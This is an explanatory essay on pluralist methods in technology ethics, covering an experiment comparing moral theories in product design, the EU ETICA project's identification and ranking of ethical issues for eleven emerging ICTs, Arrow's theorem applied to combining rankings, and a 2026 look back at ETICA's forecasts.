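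Students rated their own ethical sensitivity before and after the discussion, using statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Seo and colleagues report a positive influence, but a student can feel more perceptive without noticing more. All the groups had the same three agents, so the improvement may have come from discussing ethics for an hour rather than from hearing several perspectives. The researchers had also written down the ideas they expected from each agent and checked in simulated discussions whether the agents raised them, so they had built in some of the variety beforehand.

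Other studies show that the name of one theory can cover a wide range of work. *Is It Possible to Make Chatbots Virtuous?* (2026) turned definitions of virtues from official Vatican sources into five design patterns for chatbots. In interviews, 13 technology researchers and practitioners saw merits in the patterns but also had concerns. This pilot used only one theory, so it offers no comparison with others.

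*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) uses virtue ethics in yet another sense. The researchers assessed dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or pressure users, by consulting the codes of conduct of the ACM and the IEEE, two professional bodies in computing and engineering. Bednar and Spiekermann, however, give the ACM's code as an example of deontology. If an analyst finds that a design breaks the code, the dark patterns researchers would credit virtue ethics with the discovery, while Bednar and Spiekermann would credit deontology.

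These studies compare sets of questions that researchers have derived from theories, so a theory may seem unproductive only because its question was poor. Bednar and Spiekermann think their utilitarian question drew out so many intrinsic values because it asked what would happen if many people used the product, rather than what would follow from a single act.

### How could researchers measure the gain?

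A longer list of values is not necessarily a better one. Bednar and Spiekermann based the courier app on Foodora, a delivery company the press has criticised since 2017 for its low pay and tough policies. In the utilitarian analysis, three of the 12 students mentioned fairness, three mentioned safety and seven mentioned service quality. A tally gives each value the same weight, so a student who wrote only that injured riders might lose shifts would have scored one point, while a student who listed convenience, comfort and novelty would have scored three.

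Researchers would need an agreed list of issues to calculate what proportion each method finds, and no such list exists. A panel of experts could draw one up, but utilitarians would produce a different list from virtue ethicists. If researchers instead waited to see which problems occurred, they would miss the harms that designers prevented because someone had warned them, and any that nobody noticed.

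Differences between participants are a further problem. The average person or team had 17.8 new value ideas across the three theories, with a standard deviation of 6.8. Someone one standard deviation above the average therefore had about 14 more ideas than someone one standard deviation below it, while virtue ethics and deontology together added only 8.4 ideas for the average participant. Some of this variation may come from effort or from working in teams, but it suggests that the choice of analyst can matter more than the choice of theories. Because each student used all three theories, Bednar and Spiekermann could compare the theories without the risk that one had attracted better students, but they could not tell whether an experienced ethicist with one theory would notice more than a student with three.

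A better experiment would randomly assign people to different methods, with equal time and teaching. Some would apply one theory in three rounds, and others would apply three theories for one round each, in varying order. A further group would work from a published list, and another would only answer a plain question, such as who might be better or worse off. This would separate the effect of the theories from the effect of thinking about a product for longer. Everyone would first analyse a practice product without any theory, so that the researchers could allow for differences in skill. Participants would need to include experienced engineers and ethicists as well as students.

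Judges with different moral views, along with people the product affects, such as couriers or parents, could rate how serious each issue is and whether it should change the design, without knowing which method produced it. The score should depend on these ratings, not on the number of ideas. When the judges disagree, the researchers should publish each judge's results separately, because an average would hide the moral disagreement that makes scoring difficult. The researchers could also include an older product whose effects are now known, if they can find participants who have never heard of it.

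The researchers should also compare the combined lists of three people who used the same theory with the combined lists of three people who each used a different one, because three people will nearly always think of more issues than one person. If three utilitarians found as many serious issues as a utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist, a company could get the same benefit by adding people to the team, without teaching them more moral philosophy.

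## How did the ETICA project collect ethical issues without choosing a theory?

In Bednar and Spiekermann's experiment, students found ethical issues by applying moral theories to a product. The ETICA researchers also wanted a wide range of issues, but they collected issues that other people had already raised, whatever moral theory those people held.

ETICA stands for "Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications". The project ran from April 2009 to May 2011 as part of the EU's Seventh Framework Programme for research. Twelve partners from seven EU countries took part, and Bernd Stahl of De Montfort University in Britain coordinated them. They wanted to find out which ICTs were emerging, which ethical issues these would raise, and what policy makers could do before the issues became serious.

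The partners divided the work into identification, evaluation and governance. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology, including van den Hoven, identified the ethical issues. Other partners then evaluated the technologies from the standpoints of law, gender studies, technology assessment and the ethics of European institutions. A team in Namur, Belgium, studied how public bodies deal with such issues.

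### Choosing eleven technologies

Because nobody can list every device that may exist in 15 years, the partners defined a technology broadly, as a high-level system of people and machines that could change the way humans interact with the world. According to CORDIS, they reasoned that single devices rarely affect people's lives in an ethically relevant way. The ethically relevant effects are large changes in what people are able and free to do.

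To find such technologies, the partners used discourse analysis, reading documents about future ICT and classifying the expectations in them. They read government and funding documents to learn what politicians wanted to support, and publications from research institutions to learn what researchers were working on. They chose these documents partly because the writers had the expertise and political power to make their plans come true. This is sensible, since an official who controls a research budget can help bring about what she predicts.

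Ikonen, Kanerva and colleagues (2010), in *Emerging technologies report*, describe how the partners did this work in a shared online database. They sorted the entries into three categories:

- technologies, such as embedded systems and the future internet
- application examples, such as service robots for the elderly and quantum cryptography
- artefacts, such as intelligent vehicles and wireless sensor networks.

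For every entry, the ETICA researchers also noted capabilities, constraints, social impacts and critical issues. They recorded which artefacts and applications went with each technology, so they could see which entries belonged together.

Stahl, in *How to Address Ethics of Emerging ICTs*, reports that the analysis produced more than 100 technologies, 70 application examples and 40 artefacts. The partners combined them into eleven high-level technologies:

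- affective computing
- ambient intelligence: surroundings with built-in computers that respond to the people in them
- artificial intelligence
- bioelectronics: electronic devices that work with living tissue
- cloud computing: storing data and running software on a provider's remote machines
- future internet, including everyday objects connected to the network
- human-machine symbiosis: close coupling of people and machines
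- neuroelectronics: electronics that connects to the brain and nerves or records their activity
- quantum computing: computing that exploits the quantum behaviour of very small particles
- robotics
- virtual and augmented reality.

Stahl and Flick acknowledge that this method could have blind spots, because governments and research institutions influence each other's expectations. As a check, the partners held focus groups with technology users, surveyed the leaders of development projects and compared their list with one compiled from current futures research. They also knew that their categories overlapped. Ambient intelligence could have included most of the others, for example, and bioelectronics and neuroelectronics have many of the same applications.

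The partners then described every technology under the same headings: name, history and definitions, defining features, application areas, relation to other technologies, critical issues and references. Under "defining features", they tried to state how the technology changes the way people interact with the world. For the ethical analysis, the Delft philosophers worked from these features and turned to the application examples only when the features gave them too little to analyse.

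### What counted as an ethical issue

The philosophers followed the rule of descriptive pluralism, which meant reporting what scholars said and trying to include many different voices. Suppose a Kantian writes that emotion-reading software treats people merely as means, a utilitarian writes that it will make them anxious, and a virtue ethicist writes that it will make them insincere. An analyst following the rule would record all three concerns without deciding which author has the right theory. This let a large group of researchers begin without first agreeing on moral philosophy.

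The analysts still had to judge which publications belonged to ICT ethics, and whether an author was presenting something as an ethical issue or only mentioning it. For example, an engineer might report, as a technical fault, that a robot sometimes drops what it is carrying. If the robot carries patients, the fault is also a moral matter, but the engineer has not presented it as one. The rule therefore works best for authors who use moral language openly.

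A descriptive rule also gives no guidance on what to do about an issue. The Namur partners held that description is not enough for ethics, which concerns what people ought to do.

### Mapping the literature

The Delft team began by mapping the terms that scholars used. For *Bibliometric Mapping of Computer and Information Ethics*, Heersmink, van den Hoven and colleagues (2010) collected the titles and abstracts of 1,038 articles published between 2003 and 2009 in twelve journals and three sets of conference proceedings. Six of the journals dealt explicitly with the ethics of information and ICT. The other six, including *AI & Society* and *Neuroethics*, covered neighbouring fields, and the team took only their articles related to ICT.

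A computer program searched these texts for noun phrases, which the team defined as strings of nouns and adjectives that end in a noun. It found 1,368 phrases that occurred at least six times. The researchers manually removed 661 that reveal little about the field, such as "author" and "abstract". An algorithm then selected 400 of the remaining 707, favoring specific terms such as "informational privacy" over general ones such as "need".

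For each of the 79,800 possible pairs of the 400 terms, the team then counted the articles in which both terms appeared in the title or abstract. Suppose that "camera" appeared with "surveillance" in twelve articles and with "classroom" in one. VOSviewer, the program that drew the map, would tend to place "camera" nearer to "surveillance" than to "classroom". It minimizes the sum of the squared distances between terms, giving more weight to pairs with a stronger relation. It also keeps the average distance fixed, because otherwise every term could end up at the same point. A flat map cannot reflect all 79,800 relations exactly, so the positions are a compromise.

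The program also grouped terms that often occurred together. The team tried more groups but found that three gave the most satisfactory interpretation. The first group had "privacy" as its central term and also included consent, surveillance, terrorism and legislation. The second, around "internet", contained terms for online places, such as blogs and virtual worlds, and for social matters, such as friendship and political participation. The third, around "ethics", contained terms about moral responsibility, teaching and the computing profession, along with robots and artificial intelligence.

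The program did not use the meanings of words, so the map needs careful reading. "Hope" and "adult" are close together, perhaps only because each often appears with "internet". "Data protection" and "personal data" are in the ethics cluster, away from "privacy". Heersmink and colleagues attribute this to Americans mostly writing about "privacy" and Europeans about "data protection". Searching only for "privacy" could therefore miss many European articles on much the same concern.

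The philosophers used the map as a starting point, but it did not show which issues a technology raised, so they reviewed the literature on each technology in detail. Where ICT ethicists had written nothing relevant, the philosophers looked at publications from adjacent fields.

### Robotics, from description to issues

Robotics illustrates the procedure well because the field is decades old and ethicists have written extensively about it. The application examples in the partners' grid included service robots for the elderly. The people who later discussed the description of robotics considered machines that improve human performance, military robots and companion robots. On the term map, "robot" was in the ethics cluster, which also had a separate group of terms about whether artificial agents can be moral agents.

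The philosophers then looked for issues raised by the general features of robots. Robots can move around, which gives them new ways to collect data and so threatens privacy. People can also use them to be present at a distance, which helps if it keeps someone out of danger but can lead to social exclusion.

Robots can also act with some autonomy, and most of the philosophers' questions concerned this. They recorded disputes about who is responsible or liable when a robot causes harm, whether engineers can or should make robots behave ethically, and at what stage a robot should have rights. They also noted the fear that robots will compete with humans and overtake them. Stahl and Flick add that robots already compete with humans to some extent when they take over work and cause unemployment.

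Starting from a single theory would probably have shortened this list. Many utilitarians would remove robot rights unless robots could suffer, and a Kantian would want to know whether they could reason. The philosophers kept the issue because scholars discussed it. Their list is therefore a good guide to the arguments a robot maker may face, but it puts unemployment alongside rights for machines that nobody had yet built, without separating present harms from remote possibilities.

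### What recurred and what was missing

The analysts found that privacy and autonomy were relevant to most of the eleven technologies, partly because the technologies are closely related. Stahl also lists data protection, intellectual property and security among the recurring issues. He distinguishes these from less obvious issues that were not yet regulated, such as persuasion, the responsibility of designers and users, unequal access, and the effect of technology on how people see human beings.

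The same word can refer to different problems. In neuroelectronics, autonomy concerned a person's control over her own mind. In cloud computing, it concerned whether customers could still make informed choices once a provider held their data. In virtual reality, it concerned whether users could control the environment around them. Protecting autonomy would require very different measures in each field, so how often the word appears is a poor guide to what should be done.

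Scholars had discussed artificial intelligence, robotics and human-machine symbiosis in depth, but the analysts found almost no relevant articles on quantum computing or bioelectronics, so they could say very little about the ethics of either. For quantum computing, they mostly expected existing problems to get worse. They also noted speculation that quantum computers could make current encryption useless, with consequences for security and perhaps for freedom of speech.

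The issues also ranged from everyday complaints to speculation. Many concerns about the future internet were stronger versions of problems people already had online, while some concerns about robots and affective computing depended on machines that researchers were not close to building.

The analysts also found that scholars mainly used moral concepts from before the internet, although some needed new interpretations. This only weakly supports Deborah Johnson's view that computers change old moral problems more than they create new ones, because scholars who learned the older concepts may use them to describe even new problems.

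### The summer school comparison

The project presented its ethical analysis to outsiders twice in 2010. In April, 44 people attended a feedback meeting in Tarragona, Spain (Heersmink, Timmermans and colleagues, 2010, *Normative issues workshop report*). In August, Stahl and Flick ran a workshop at a summer school in Helsingborg, Sweden. They asked the participants to think of issues themselves, which allowed a closer comparison.

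The summer school was a joint event with an international federation of computing societies and PrimeLife, a research project on privacy and identity. ETICA had invited master's and doctoral students from different disciplines. The workshop participants chose from the eleven technologies, used ETICA's descriptions and discussed which ethical issues they expected. They covered eight, leaving out ambient intelligence, artificial intelligence and human-machine symbiosis. Stahl and Flick then compared the participants' answers with the Delft analysis. The table gives examples for five technologies.

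| Technology | Both groups | Only the participants | Only the analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | Responsibility for robots' actions, robot rights | Killing by remote control, enhancements that only the rich can afford | Data collection by mobile robots, unemployment |
| Affective computing | Influence on behaviour, outsiders' access to emotional data | Misread emotions, people getting used to obsequious machines | Unrealistic expectations of machines that seem to understand emotions |
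| Neuroelectronics | Informed consent | Torture, lie detection | Responsibility for "criminal thoughts" |
| Quantum computing | Broken encryption | Whether the motive is the common good or profit | Freedom of speech |
| Cloud computing | Dependence on one provider, loss of control over data | Data that users cannot permanently delete | Difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people are involved |

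Stahl and Flick found significant overlap and concluded that the project's analyses were compatible with what educated lay people would see. The overlap is encouraging but does not prove much. ETICA's descriptions had a section on critical issues, so participants who read the whole description had already seen some of the concerns they were supposed to think of. Stahl and Flick also compared summaries of the discussions without counting how many issues each group had missed.

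They explain the differences mainly by what each group concentrated on. Each description contained about five application examples, and the participants based much of their discussion on these, while the analysts worked from the defining features. People thinking about a military robot soon imagine an operator who goes to the office and kills someone on another continent. An analyst thinking about robots in general is more likely to write "responsibility". That term covers the case, but a defence ministry could easily agree that responsibility is important without considering what it is like to kill from an office.

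Stahl and Flick also suggest that the participants thought so much about privacy because it was the theme of the summer school. The theme cannot be the whole explanation, since in their summary of the robotics discussion only the analysts raise privacy.

The analysts had found little literature on bioelectronics, but the participants worried that enhancement would change people's idea of a normal human, that someone might control another person's actions remotely, and that rich people would gain an unfair advantage. The analysts had some similar concerns, partly because bioelectronics overlaps with neuroelectronics. A short discussion among students is therefore an easy way to add to a small literature, although nobody knows yet which of their worries are realistic.

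The participants also separated ethical issues from social ones. When they discussed robots, they called unequal access a social issue and responsibility an ethical one. Applying ETICA's rule strictly to their answers would have excluded unequal access, which the project itself counted as an ethical issue for several technologies. Whether an issue gets onto a descriptive list can therefore depend on what people call it.

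### Objections to the method

The issues scholars discuss most are not necessarily the most important. Heersmink and colleagues write that privacy is so prominent because privacy problems resonate with personal experience and easily start academic and public debate. These are good reasons for writing an article about privacy, but they do not show that privacy is more important than, say, the energy that computers use.

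ETICA's defenders can answer that the analysts did not claim the most discussed issues were the most important. They collected issues first, and other partners later ranked the technologies. This is a fair answer for issues that received too much attention, but not for those that received none, because nobody can rank an issue that is missing from the list. A later evaluation in the project found that academic work on computer ethics was very much centred on human beings. The project's final recommendations included raising awareness of issues about animals and the environment, so the partners noticed this gap, but they needed a source outside the ICT ethics literature to see it.

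The method also has other gaps because the data for the term map contained only English-language articles and no books or newspapers. *Neuroethics*, one of the journals most likely to cover brain technology, had begun publication only in 2008. Few ethicists usually write about a technology in early development, so the method works least well when early warning would be most useful. Reading adjacent fields, as the Delft team did, only partly solves this problem.

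Experts may also frame issues differently from the people affected, which the Namur partners criticised within the project itself.

Brey (2012), in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, thought that ETICA's approach was possibly the most elaborate and promising so far, but he found that many of the analyses concerned generic properties of a technology, and that the researchers often considered too few artefacts and applications and described them in too little detail. Generic issues, such as the radioactive waste from nuclear energy, arise in almost any use of a technology. Brey argued that specific uses may matter more, and that the issues with nuclear weapons are probably more important than those with nuclear technology in general.

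The summer school supports this criticism. The participants thought of remote killing and torture because they had particular uses in mind, and Stahl and Flick themselves asked how ethicists could include more detailed, application-oriented analyses. The analysts' preference for defining features had this drawback, but applications are almost unlimited in number, and a project that tried to describe them all would never have finished. Brey's own method, presented in the same article, gives applications a much larger place.

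Brey also doubted that ETICA had used a futures studies approach, because the main texts in which the researchers looked for ethical issues were not based on futures research. *Identifying the ethics of emerging information and communication technologies* (Stahl, Heersmink and colleagues, 2010) had presented the method as one that "goes beyond established futures methodologies". The partners did compare their list of technologies with futures research, but this does not answer Brey's objection, which is about the sources for ethical issues. For those, the Delft team relied on scholars who were mostly not trying to forecast anything, so an ethicist writing about robots in 2008 may have been thinking of robots that already existed.

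His account of the method is not entirely accurate, however. He writes that most of the values the researchers used to identify issues came from a prior checklist, but Stahl and Flick describe a literature review. The difference matters because someone has to decide in advance which values go on a checklist, and the rule was meant to avoid that decision.

### Foresight as input to debate

The project said it practised foresight and did not claim to know the future. Stahl and Flick explain that foresight means outlining several possible futures so that people can discuss which ones they want and what to do now to bring them about. According to CORDIS, the partners said their claims to truth were weaker than those of traditional scientific research. They claimed only that their findings were well-grounded and reasonable to discuss.

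This reply works well against the complaint that a particular prediction may be false, but less well against the complaint that issues are missing. People who receive a list of issues from experts tend to discuss what is on it, and a policy maker may take a short list to mean that a technology is harmless. The lists for quantum computing and bioelectronics were short because few people had written about those technologies, and readers need to know this before they use the lists to decide what to fund or regulate. There is also a strong case for Brey's request for more detailed applications if the purpose is to discuss several possible futures, since people can discuss a future more easily when they know what someone in it might do with the technology.

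The partners also expected their results to go out of date quickly and called them a snapshot. When the project ended, they moved the technology descriptions and ethical analyses to a wiki that anyone could consult, as a first step towards a permanent observatory for ICT ethics. A wiki is easier to correct than a printed report, but only if people whose concerns differ from the partners' know about it and keep adding to it.

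## How were the issues ranked without a common standard?

The Delft philosophers had compiled lists of issues for eleven technologies, but a research funder who can pay for only two or three ethical studies needs to know where to begin. One of ETICA's objectives on CORDIS was to "grade and rank foreseeable ethical risks". The partners had no agreed moral theory to rank them by, so four teams judged the technologies from four standpoints, and a workshop of experts combined the results.

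The workshop's final list ranks technologies, not issues. It can help a funder decide whether to study robots before cloud computing, but not whether safety should take priority over privacy when a particular robot threatens privacy to keep people safe.

### The four evaluations

The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, Germany, led this stage. According to the institute's project page, *ETICA*, the four standpoints were technology assessment, ethics, gender and law, and the teams were to pay special attention to the EU's new member states.

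Michael Rader's team at ITAS wrote a small case study of each technology, drawing on existing technology assessments, which are studies of a technology's likely effects, often done for parliaments and other public bodies. The team asked when practical uses would spread, and how likely and urgent controversies were. According to CORDIS, the aim was to separate hype from likely reality. Artificial intelligence (AI), for example, had been through two "winters" because it failed to meet exaggerated expectations. But the team thought hype could also distract people from a promising core. They found enough concerns about all eleven technologies to justify funders considering ethics or social impact when they evaluate research proposals. But the practical uses of cloud and quantum computing were still so unclear that the team advised watching developments before choosing what to analyse.

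Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg evaluated the technologies by the "Ethics of European Institutions", which they reconstructed from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the opinions of official ethics committees and other EU documents. They highlighted the values of human dignity, freedom, freedom of research, privacy and justice, and also used the principles of proportionality, precaution and transparency. They considered a technology likely to become an ethical issue if it might conflict with these values. They put ambient intelligence, human-machine symbiosis, neuroelectronics and robotics in the highest class, "very high likelihood", because these might affect human dignity. They rated the likelihood for affective computing, AI, bioelectronics and virtual and augmented reality as "high".

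Capurro had helped write one of these official opinions himself, as a rapporteur with Stefano Rodotà for the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Ethical aspects of ICT implants in the human body* (2005). Implants are central to neuroelectronics and human-machine symbiosis, two of the technologies in the highest class. His experience made him well qualified to interpret the opinions, but it also means that they were not a fully independent check on his views.

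The gender team, at the University of Łódź in Poland, reviewed about 100 publications using critical discourse analysis, a method that treats texts as evidence of social practices. Oleksy, Just and Zapedowska-Kling (2012), in *Gender issues in information and communication technologies (ICTs)*, explain that they chose publications whose keywords, abstracts or indexes showed an interest in gender. They found so little about neuroelectronics, quantum computing, human-machine symbiosis and robotics that they could hardly estimate the effects. CORDIS reports that the team saw potential for six other technologies, including affective computing, AI and cloud computing, to improve equality between men and women in the labour market. The literature suggested these gains were possible, but no one had measured them. The team also regarded women's unequal part in designing and producing ICT as an ethical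 problem in itself.

The lawyers, from the Eötvös Károly Policy Institute in Budapest, started from human dignity, equality and the rule of law. In *Regulating the future*, Szekely, Szabo and Vissy describe searching the whole body of EU law for 50 terms, two to seven for each technology. They found "artificial intelligence" in 39 documents, "virtual reality" in 31 and "internet of things" in 29, but no mention of "bioelectronics" or "software robot".

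There were 182 hits in total. Stahl describes this as a review of 182 legal documents, but Szekely and colleagues warn that many hits were drafts and later versions of the same text. Some had nothing to do with technology; in one court case, "autonomous agents" meant people making decisions about their own lives. Only two hits were binding laws, and neither contained rules on emerging technologies. The future internet was the only real exception to this neglect, as the EU had set up an expert group on it in August 2010.

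The search shows that lawmakers rarely named these technologies, but existing laws could still apply to them. Szekely and colleagues recommend technology-neutral law, meaning general rules that apply whatever device people use, and point out that data protection law already worked this way. A company that stored customers' records with a cloud provider therefore had legal duties even if no law contained the word "cloud". The lawyers doubted that these duties were enough, because a provider can keep data anywhere in the world and customers may not understand what they are consenting to.

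### From four verdicts to one list

According to Stahl, the workshop found that some technologies were so closely related that people should consider them together. It then suggested a ranking based on how likely each technology was to come into existence and how likely it was to raise ethical debate. The table compares this ranking with Capurro and Nagenborg's classes.

| Place | Technologies | Capurro and Nagenborg's class |
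|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambient intelligence | Very high |
| 2 | Virtual and augmented reality | High |
| 3 | Future internet | In neither class |
| 4 | Robotics, AI, affective computing | Very high for robotics, high for the others |
| 5 | Neuroelectronics, bioelectronics, human-machine symbiosis | High for bioelectronics, very high for the others |
| 6 | Cloud computing | In neither class |
| 7 | Quantum computing | In neither class |

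Two of the four technologies that most threatened human dignity ranked only fifth, below the future internet, which was in neither class. The first criterion probably explains much of this, since networked household objects were closer to the market in 2011 than electronic links to the brain.

According to CORDIS, the goal was to rank technologies by the severity of the issues they raise, but neither criterion measures severity. An implant that severely harmed a few hundred patients might cause less debate than a website that annoyed millions, and would then rank lower. Likelihood of debate is easier to agree on than severity, because people with different moral theories can make the same prediction about what newspapers will discuss.

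The four verdicts were also about different things. If gender scholars have written almost nothing about neuroelectronics, that could be a reason to move it up the list, because nobody has checked, or to leave it where it is, because nobody has found a problem. If affective computing might improve women's chances at work, it deserves support, but it isn't obvious where a benefit belongs on a list of risks. The urgency of a gap in the law depends on whether people are about to use the technology or it will never leave the laboratory. Workshop participants therefore had to interpret each verdict before combining them.

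### A constructed example of a circle

Even four complete rankings of the same kind might not combine into one. The following example is invented, and ETICA's teams did not submit these rankings. Three teams rank three technologies by how urgently they need attention:

| Team | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Neuroelectronics | Cloud computing | Affective computing |
| Gender | Affective computing | Neuroelectronics | Cloud computing |
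| Law | Cloud computing | Affective computing | Neuroelectronics |

Each team's concerns are sensible. The ethicists worry most about devices that can alter a person's mind. The gender researchers suspect that software trained mostly on men's faces will misread women. The lawyers are most concerned about data that companies keep outside the EU's jurisdiction.

The chair proposes to compare the technologies in pairs and follow the majority. The ethics and gender teams rank neuroelectronics above cloud computing, and the ethics and law teams rank cloud computing above affective computing. Neuroelectronics should therefore rank above affective computing, but the gender and law teams rank it below. The majority's preferences go in a circle, with every technology losing to another by two votes to one, although each team's own ranking is consistent.

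The chair could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining technology in the second. If she begins with neuroelectronics against cloud computing, neuroelectronics wins and then loses to affective computing. If she begins with cloud computing against affective computing, cloud computing wins and then loses to neuroelectronics. Whichever technology she leaves until last will win.

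Instead, she could give each technology two points for a first place and one for a second. Each technology then has three points. Now suppose the ethicists move cloud computing from second to third. Affective computing gains a point and leads neuroelectronics four to three, although no team has changed its mind about which of those two is more urgent.

### Arrow's theorem and engineering design

The American economist Kenneth Arrow showed in the early 1950s that difficulties like these do not come from a poor choice of voting rule. His theorem concerns any rule that turns several people's rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent ranking. Applied to the teams, it sets four conditions:

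- The rule works for any rankings the teams submit.
- If every team puts one technology above another, so does the combined ranking.
- The order of two technologies in the combined ranking depends only on how the teams order those two.
- No single team's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule that always produces a consistent ranking can meet all four conditions. Majority voting on pairs meets them but does not always produce a consistent ranking. The points system always produces one but breaks the third condition, as the ethicists' second thoughts about cloud computing showed.

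Engineers face a similar problem when they choose a design by several criteria, with each criterion taking the place of a voter. A designer who compares three pumps by price, weight and noise may find that each pump beats one of the others on two of the three criteria. In 1999, the engineering researchers Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued that Arrow's theorem does not limit such choices, because a designer, unlike a society of voters, can compare and weight her own criteria. Maarten Franssen, a philosopher at Delft, replied in 2005 that it does. A pump's weight in kilograms does not measure how strongly anyone should prefer a lighter pump to a quieter one.

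The dispute is about how much information people have when they choose. If the designer can say how many decibels a kilogram is worth, she has more than three rankings and can avoid the circle. ETICA would have needed a similar exchange rate, for example between a threat to dignity and a gain in gender equality. A monist can claim to have such a rate in principle. Pluralists often doubt that a general rate exists, but most think people can still compare particular cases.

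Arrow's result concerns fixed rules applied to rankings, so it does not show that ETICA's ranking was arbitrary. Experts at a workshop can give reasons and change their minds until their rankings no longer conflict. Circular results also arise only with some combinations of rankings. However, outsiders cannot repeat the discussion. Stahl gives the workshop's criteria and final ranking but not the steps between them, so a reader cannot tell why the future internet came above robotics or whether a different group would have agreed.

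In *The jobs of others*, Rader (2012) later blamed exaggerated hopes for interdisciplinary research partly on too little attention to how people organise it. ETICA could easily have published each team's ranking, the workshop's changes and the reasons for them, which would have let readers disagree with one step without rejecting the whole list.

### Does the EU Charter provide a common standard?

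Capurro and Nagenborg's list of values had political authority. The EU proclaimed its Charter in 2000 and made it legally binding in December 2009, eight months after ETICA began. Whether a standard that governments have already accepted solves the problem of ranking depends on how an analyst uses it.

One way is to use official texts to predict what European institutions will object to. This extends descriptive pluralism from scholars to officials, and an analyst can do it without agreeing with the officials. Capurro and Nagenborg's classes fit this reading because they concern how likely something is to become an issue.

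The other way is to treat a conflict with the Charter as a reason to change or stop a technology. Stahl (2016), in *Ethics of European institutions as normative foundation of responsible research and innovation*, considered their work as a possible justification for intervening in research. Von Schomberg (2013), in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, gave a political argument for a similar approach. He doubted that communities with competing ideas of the good life could agree on what research is for, but thought funders could appeal to the "democratically agreed" targets in the Treaty on European Union.

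This use of EU law is still pluralist in one respect, because the Charter contains many rights without deriving them from one value, and a utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept it for their own reasons. The Charter also makes analysts look beyond the most familiar issue. FIDIS, an EU-funded research network on identity, chose it to assess emerging technology partly because earlier work had concentrated on privacy and neglected other rights, such as the integrity of the person.

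A list of agreed values does not resolve conflicts between them, however. Von Schomberg's targets include a highly competitive economy, full employment and a high level of environmental protection. A factory robot may increase competitiveness at the expense of employment. *Robotic technologies and fundamental rights*, a study of the Charter and robotics, also found conflicts, and proposed shared norms, standards and guidelines to connect abstract rights with practice.

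The same difficulty arises in a single household. A robot might help an old man keep living at home by filming him in case he falls. The Charter recognises elderly people's right to a life of dignity and independence, and also a right to respect for private life. His daughter can cite the first right in favour of the camera, he can cite the second against it, and both can appeal to dignity.

The Charter gives only dignity a special place. Article 1 declares it inviolable, whereas Article 52 allows lawmakers to limit rights such as privacy if the limits are proportionate. Capurro and Nagenborg put technologies that might affect dignity in their highest class. An analyst who uses that class to decide what needs attention first has adopted a ranking of values based on political agreement, even if she has not adopted a moral theory.

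That is a defensible choice for a public funder, who has to justify decisions to citizens of every moral outlook. Agreement among governments is a weaker reason for an individual ethicist, because governments can agree on a mistaken priority. The agreement is also limited, since countries can accept the same Charter and still disagree about what dignity forbids. *“EU”: Short for “Ethical” Union* (2015), a study of ethics in EU law, cites the European Commission's conclusion, in a report on embryonic stem cells, that each member state remains free to legislate on ethical matters.

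### ETICA's expectations in 2026

ETICA ended in 2011, so its horizon of 10 to 15 years fell between 2021 and 2026. Anyone checking its judgements has to separate errors about when a technology would spread from errors about which moral issues it would raise. Errors about moral issues are harder to check, because a new law shows only that legislators took an issue seriously.

The partners' clearest error of timing was about cloud computing. They doubted its "true importance", partly because it repackaged years-old ideas, and wondered whether it would remain restricted to certain uses. But an idea's age is poor evidence that it will not spread, and Amazon had been selling cloud storage since 2006. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported that about 45% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees bought cloud services in 2023.

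The partners described the ethical issues much better than they judged the timing. The Delft analysts had recorded customers' dependence on one provider, and the lawyers had asked for more transparency and a clear division of responsibility. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires providers to make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor. But the timing error led the partners to rank cloud computing sixth and to advise waiting before anyone chose topics for ethical analysis.

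The Delft analysts were right about the timing of quantum computing. They expected that it probably would not mature within about ten years, and in 2021 it was still largely experimental. But the most serious issue on their short list, the threat to encryption, did not depend on the technology being mature. Someone can copy encrypted medical or diplomatic files now and decrypt them once a powerful enough machine exists. For this reason, the US standards agency NIST published its first encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers in August 2024, and in June 2025 EU governments published a joint plan for all member states to begin switching to such encryption by the end of 2026. The accurate forecast therefore supported a doubtful priority, because the workshop's first criterion counted against quantum computing even though its consequences could begin before it worked.

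AI turned out to matter far more than its shared fourth place among ETICA's eleven technologies suggests. In March 2021, almost exactly ten years after ETICA presented its recommendations in the European Parliament, the Parliament's technology panel held an online workshop with three EU-funded projects. García Higuera, Kritikos and colleagues (2021) explain in *Prioritising ethical principles in the governance of disruptive technologies* that the organisers had the forthcoming law on AI in mind. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Ethical and societal challenges of the approaching technological storm* (July 2022) described AI as driving the development of several other technologies, including robotics and networked objects. Eurostat found that 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025.

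Virtual reality, ranked second, developed more slowly. *Assessment and selection of tech families* (2022), from the later EU project TechEthos, still counted extended reality, which includes virtual and augmented reality, among "new and emerging technologies", along with neurotechnologies. The partners were again wrong about timing, but this does not show that they misjudged what virtual reality might do to its users.

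For AI, the lawyers wanted people to know whether they are dealing with a human being or a machine, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 includes a duty to tell them. They also wanted a ban on torturing humanlike robots, which the EU has not adopted. The gender team's emphasis on possible gains seems too hopeful. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program because it marked down applications containing the word "women's". The team's warning about women's unequal part in design has held up better. Stahl's list of issues, which he calls incomplete, has no entry for the energy that data centres consume or for the low-paid workers who label data and filter harmful material.

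Capurro and Nagenborg's approach seems to have predicted the EU's reasoning about AI well. Grozdanovski (2023), in *The ontological congruency in the EU's data protection and data processing legislation*, describes human dignity as the "anchor" of the EU's rules on AI and data. But their standard came from European institutions, so its agreement with later European law confirms their forecast of what those institutions would care about. It does not independently support the view that dignity should come first.

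Affective computing shared fourth place with AI, and this ranking was more accurate. Companies now sell software that they say infers emotions from faces and voices, so the Delft analysts' concerns about influence on behaviour and outsiders' access to emotional data apply to existing products. The gender team had hoped that the technology would improve women's position in the labour market, but the EU has banned emotion recognition at work and in schools, with some exceptions, because lawmakers decided that the risks were too great.

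## How have later methods changed the pluralist procedure?

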